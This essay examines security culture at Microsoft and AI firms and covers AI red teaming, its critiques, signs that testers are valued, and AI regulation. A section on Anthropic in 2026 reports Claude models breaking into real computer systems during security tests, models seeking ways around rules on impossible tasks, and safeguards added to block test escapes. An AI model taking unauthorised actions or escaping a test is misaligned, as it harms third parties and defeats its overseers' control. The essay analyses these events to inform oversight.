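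*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what staff did during this "security push". They drew up threat models, which list what an attacker might want from each part of a system and how they could get it. They also reread old and new code and attacked the software themselves. The push came late in development only because the software was nearly finished when Microsoft decided to act. Microsoft's later process still included a push near the end of development, partly because it let staff check code carried over from earlier versions.

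By early 2003 the company had added a Final Security Review, in which a central security team examined a product two to six months before completion. The reviewers questioned the product team and, for major releases, attacked the software. They also rechecked bugs first classed as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. If the reviewers found many flaws, the product team was supposed to repair them and find out why its earlier checks had missed them.

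Senior leaders approved the full process, the Security Development Lifecycle, about two years after the memo, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. It became mandatory for most software that would connect to the internet, handle personal information or run inside organisations. Engineers had to take security training every year, and each product team got an adviser from the central team at the planning stage. Microsoft kept the central team small so that responsibility for security remained with the people building the product.

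The .NET team changed its practice before Gates wrote his memo, which is evidence against the idea that the leader's message came first. The team stopped work because some members already thought the bugs mattered. But Lipner and Howard say the later pushes would have been much harder without support from top management. Probably a few specialists convinced the leaders, the leaders paid for the delay, and the rules then spread the habits to thousands of engineers whom nobody had persuaded individually. There is no published survey of those engineers' beliefs to confirm the last step.

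### Did the software become safer?

In 2004 Microsoft published these counts of security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws in released software:

| Product | Period compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after an update | 13 | 3 |
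| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after an update | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures show a fall of 78%, but other counts show smaller falls. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, a fall of 61%. Microsoft elsewhere claimed 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities in the first year. The counts may differ because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, and because they may cover different periods and levels of severity. They all show an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

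Even the direction is less certain than the table suggests. The counts include only flaws that somebody found and Microsoft announced. A new server may have few users in its first year, and so fewer people looking for its flaws. Microsoft had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, and had to rate that system's bulletins afterward. The counts for SQL Server and Exchange might have fallen anyway, because each repair left one fewer flaw to find. Lipner and Howard called it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples.

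A fairer comparison would count the flaws that people found in old and new versions during the same months. Lipner and Howard come close to this when they say that a growing number of attacks on older versions failed against newer ones, but they give no figures. An AI firm could do the same by testing its new model with every attack that broke the previous one. It would also need new attacks, since the developers may have trained the new model to resist the old ones.

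### Twenty years later

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations, including US government agencies. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the hackers used a digital key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage in its cloud services, and hadn't finished the automatic system meant to take over.

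The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo. Its judgment didn't rest only on hindsight, because it found that other cloud companies had precautions that Microsoft lacked. But the board couldn't show when the drift began. Part of the problem may have been that Microsoft wrote its rules for software that customers installed themselves, and then became responsible for running services as well. Gates's memo asked for both security and reliable service, and Microsoft put reliability first when it stopped changing the keys after an outage.

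Microsoft had launched a security programme in November 2023. After the board's report, it promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to base part of senior leaders' pay on security. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that one-third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses would depend on a security review by a board committee, with advice from an independent party. Every employee also has a security goal in their performance review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*.

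These measures change what a firm rewards as well as what it says, but there is little independent evidence of their effect. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft chose the objectives and assessed its own progress.

Changes made after an incident can therefore last for years and still weaken. Microsoft's mandatory process continued after attention to the worms faded, but a later decision to suspend one precaution went uncorrected for about two years. A firm could guard against this by making every suspension of a safety practice expire after 30 days unless a named executive renews it in writing. Under that rule, someone at Microsoft would have had to defend the decision to stop changing keys many times before the attack.

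### A red team survives and an ethics team doesn't

Microsoft's AI Red Team belongs to the same security tradition. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by January 2025, so its work seems to be a regular part of product development. Microsoft Research says that the team's work also directly informs top executives.

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which also raised concerns about AI, did much worse. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated the team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles when designing products. The team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation, an executive said the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's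 models to customers very quickly.

Microsoft cut the jobs of people who asked awkward questions during design but kept those who tested products by attacking them before launch. This may be partly because successful attacks are easier to demonstrate than harms prevented by better design. The cuts don't show that Microsoft had stopped caring about harm, since it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company. But a company with a strong security culture can evidently treat other kinds of harm as less important.

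### Anthropic's changes in 2026

Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before it knew of any incident. On 30 July 2026 the company reported that its Claude models had got into real computer systems during three security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described its response and also mentioned that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, but the transfers had started in April, as Fortune (2026) also notes.

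Anthropic says its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. This is good evidence that the company could put security ahead of other goals without a public embarrassment forcing it to. But the move was temporary, and each team could return to its old work once it met set criteria, which most had done by early summer. Such criteria suit a repair project, but someone still has to keep up the checks after the engineers go back to building features.

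Also in April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it trains models on. It had been producing these environments faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and each faulty environment needed repair and fresh approval before it could be used again.

The new checks still depended on people, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. Microsoft's final review was designed to catch this kind of mistake by rechecking bugs that someone had judged harmless. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals to estimate how often reviewers are wrong.

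After the incidents, Anthropic paused security tests run by outside partners and briefly paused its own. It added software that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test and alerts a person. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. It asked partners to confirm that every test task could be solved, because models facing impossible tasks tend to look for ways around the rules.

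These are changes in practice, and several of them were costly, but they don't show that Anthropic would have found the problem on its own. The Office of Rep. Casar points out in a letter that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic agrees that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation, and says its spring security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

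Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a faulty task with no permitted solution. The harder test of its culture will come when a release is late, nobody has reported an incident for a year, and a reviewer wants to reject a training environment that another team needs.

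### When testing becomes a ceremony

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why firms may adopt practices that barely affect their work. Customers, investors and governments expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments and procedures. Having them earns approval, but following them closely can get in the way of the work, so managers keep them separate from what staff actually do, which is the original meaning of "decoupling".

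Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy says. This would happen if the chatbot company promised to test every release but skipped half of them. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. An example would be the company testing every release against a list of banned words while the chatbot keeps giving dangerous diet advice in polite language.

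*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) made a similar complaint about AI. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, examined public reports of six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half produced published examples of harmful output, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. The researchers argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

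They also wrote that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams that might recommend it usually lack the power to block it. But a model's release doesn't prove that anyone ignored the testers, since the developer may have fixed the faults well enough. The researchers acknowledged that six public cases are weak evidence of what firms do privately. They didn't dismiss red teaming itself, because in every case it seemed to reveal harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed.

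Later events have weakened their most striking result. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after internal tests, so testing can now stop a product from a leading developer. Other parts of the critique have held up better. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues still found that AI red teaming focused too narrowly on technical flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges the "healthy dose of skepticism" about such work and describes attacks on whole products under realistic conditions. Realistic attacks match testing more closely to its purpose, but they don't show whether anyone fixes what the testers find.

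Anthropic's experience includes both types of decoupling, without any sign that the company was pretending. Reviewers let faulty environments through, which left a gap between policy and practice. The audits were a failure of means, since the company carried them out but they didn't detect the problem. "Theatre" is therefore a misleading word for some ineffective testing, because it implies pretence.

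### Signs that a firm values its testers

An auditor or a board could judge whether testers have influence by tracking several signs together, since no single number shows it. However, a firm that knows which signs they track can game each one.

| Sign that testing is valued | How a firm could game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix a large share of serious findings before release | Relabel serious findings as minor, or discourage testers from reporting them | Have an outsider recheck a sample of downgraded findings |
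| Testers keep their time when the schedule slips | Start the clock before the product is ready to test | Count days from the delivery of a near-final version |
| Testers win promotion as often as developers | Hand out senior titles without authority, or promote only testers who never object | Compare pay and powers, and see what happened to testers who delayed a launch |
| Few testers leave | Replace employees with contractors, whom the figures leave out | Include contractors, and let someone independent interview leavers |
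| Managers give written reasons when they overrule testers | Reuse standard wording, or stop asking testers for recommendations | Read a random sample, and check a year later whether the reasons held up |

Suppose testers report 20 serious findings and engineers fix 12 of them (60%) before launch. If managers then relabel the other eight as moderate, the firm can say it fixed every serious finding, though it has repaired nothing more. An auditor should count expensive repairs separately, since a firm could reach 60% by fixing only the easy problems.

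Testing time is probably the easiest sign to observe. Suppose a plan gives developers 80 days and testers 20, and the developers finish 15 days late. If the launch date stays the same, the testers have five days left. If the firm delays the launch by 15 days, they keep all 20. One delayed launch may reflect some other problem with the product, but a firm that protects testing time through three or four late projects is giving up earlier launches that it wants.

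Promotions and departures are less reliable signs of a change in culture because most red teams are small. If two people leave a team of six, turnover is 33%, but one may have moved for family reasons and the other for a much larger salary. Low turnover can also mislead, since unhappy testers may stay until they receive their shares. Comparing promotion and departure rates for testers and developers at the same firm over several years helps.

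Written reasons are especially useful because they let an auditor trace a finding from the tester's report to the launch. They would also reveal disagreements that the share of faults repaired doesn't measure, such as when a manager sincerely thinks a fault is harmless. But if managers must give reasons and fear that a court will read them, they may settle the matter by telephone and leave a bland note in the file.

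### Laws, audits and competitors

Most outsiders can't see any of these signs without access to the firm's records. Mandatory audits under Illinois's SB 315 could give auditors that access even if managers objected. Auditors are well placed to discover that a firm skipped a test it had promised or launched a system before its own rules allowed. They will find it harder to judge whether a test was any good, because there may be no accepted standard for that.

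Bromley and Powell expected this problem to grow as outside monitoring increased. Monitoring makes it risky for an organisation to ignore its own policies, so more of the remaining failures are policies that people follow to little effect. An AI firm might also respond to audits by promising less, since an auditor can't find a breach of a vague commitment. Audit rules would therefore work better if the law set some minimum duties and auditors could comment on whether a firm's tests suit its risks.

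The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce the most serious risks. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risk of such a fine gives even a chief executive who doesn't value ethical testing a reason to listen to testers. It may also lead testers to focus on the harms that regulators are likely to ask about.

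The White House accord of September 2026 depends on the firms' willingness to follow it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A safety team could still use it to remind executives what they signed. But a firm that would lose a great deal by complying risks less by ignoring the accord than by ignoring a law.

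Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Microsoft Research that telecoms companies had asked the British government for binding rules in about 2018. The companies were already cooperating with its requests for expensive security work, but their boards or shareholders would ask whether the work was compulsory and whether competitors were doing it too. Once the answer to both was yes, he said, boards tended to accept the cost.

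AI firms are in a similar position with expensive precautions. Anthropic distinguishes slowing its own work when safety and speed conflict, which it can do alone, from slowing the whole field, which it says requires governments and companies to coordinate. Microsoft delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months without waiting for its competitors, but it dominated the market for personal-computer software and had plenty of other income, and its customers were angry about the worms. Competition can favour safety when customers suffer the harm themselves and can tell which product is safer, but it helps much less when the harm falls on someone else, such as when a model in testing attacks a company that never bought it.

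Rules that apply to every firm can also protect the largest ones. The telecoms companies wanted to help write the rules for their industry, and Martin warns that impossibly high standards can shut out new competitors before they sell anything. He also criticises rules that require only that a firm carry out an assessment, because the firm can comply while neglecting the defences that matter most. Lawmakers could limit both problems by applying the most costly duties only to firms that train the most powerful models, and by having auditors check how a few serious findings were handled, from the first report to the fix, instead of counting documents.
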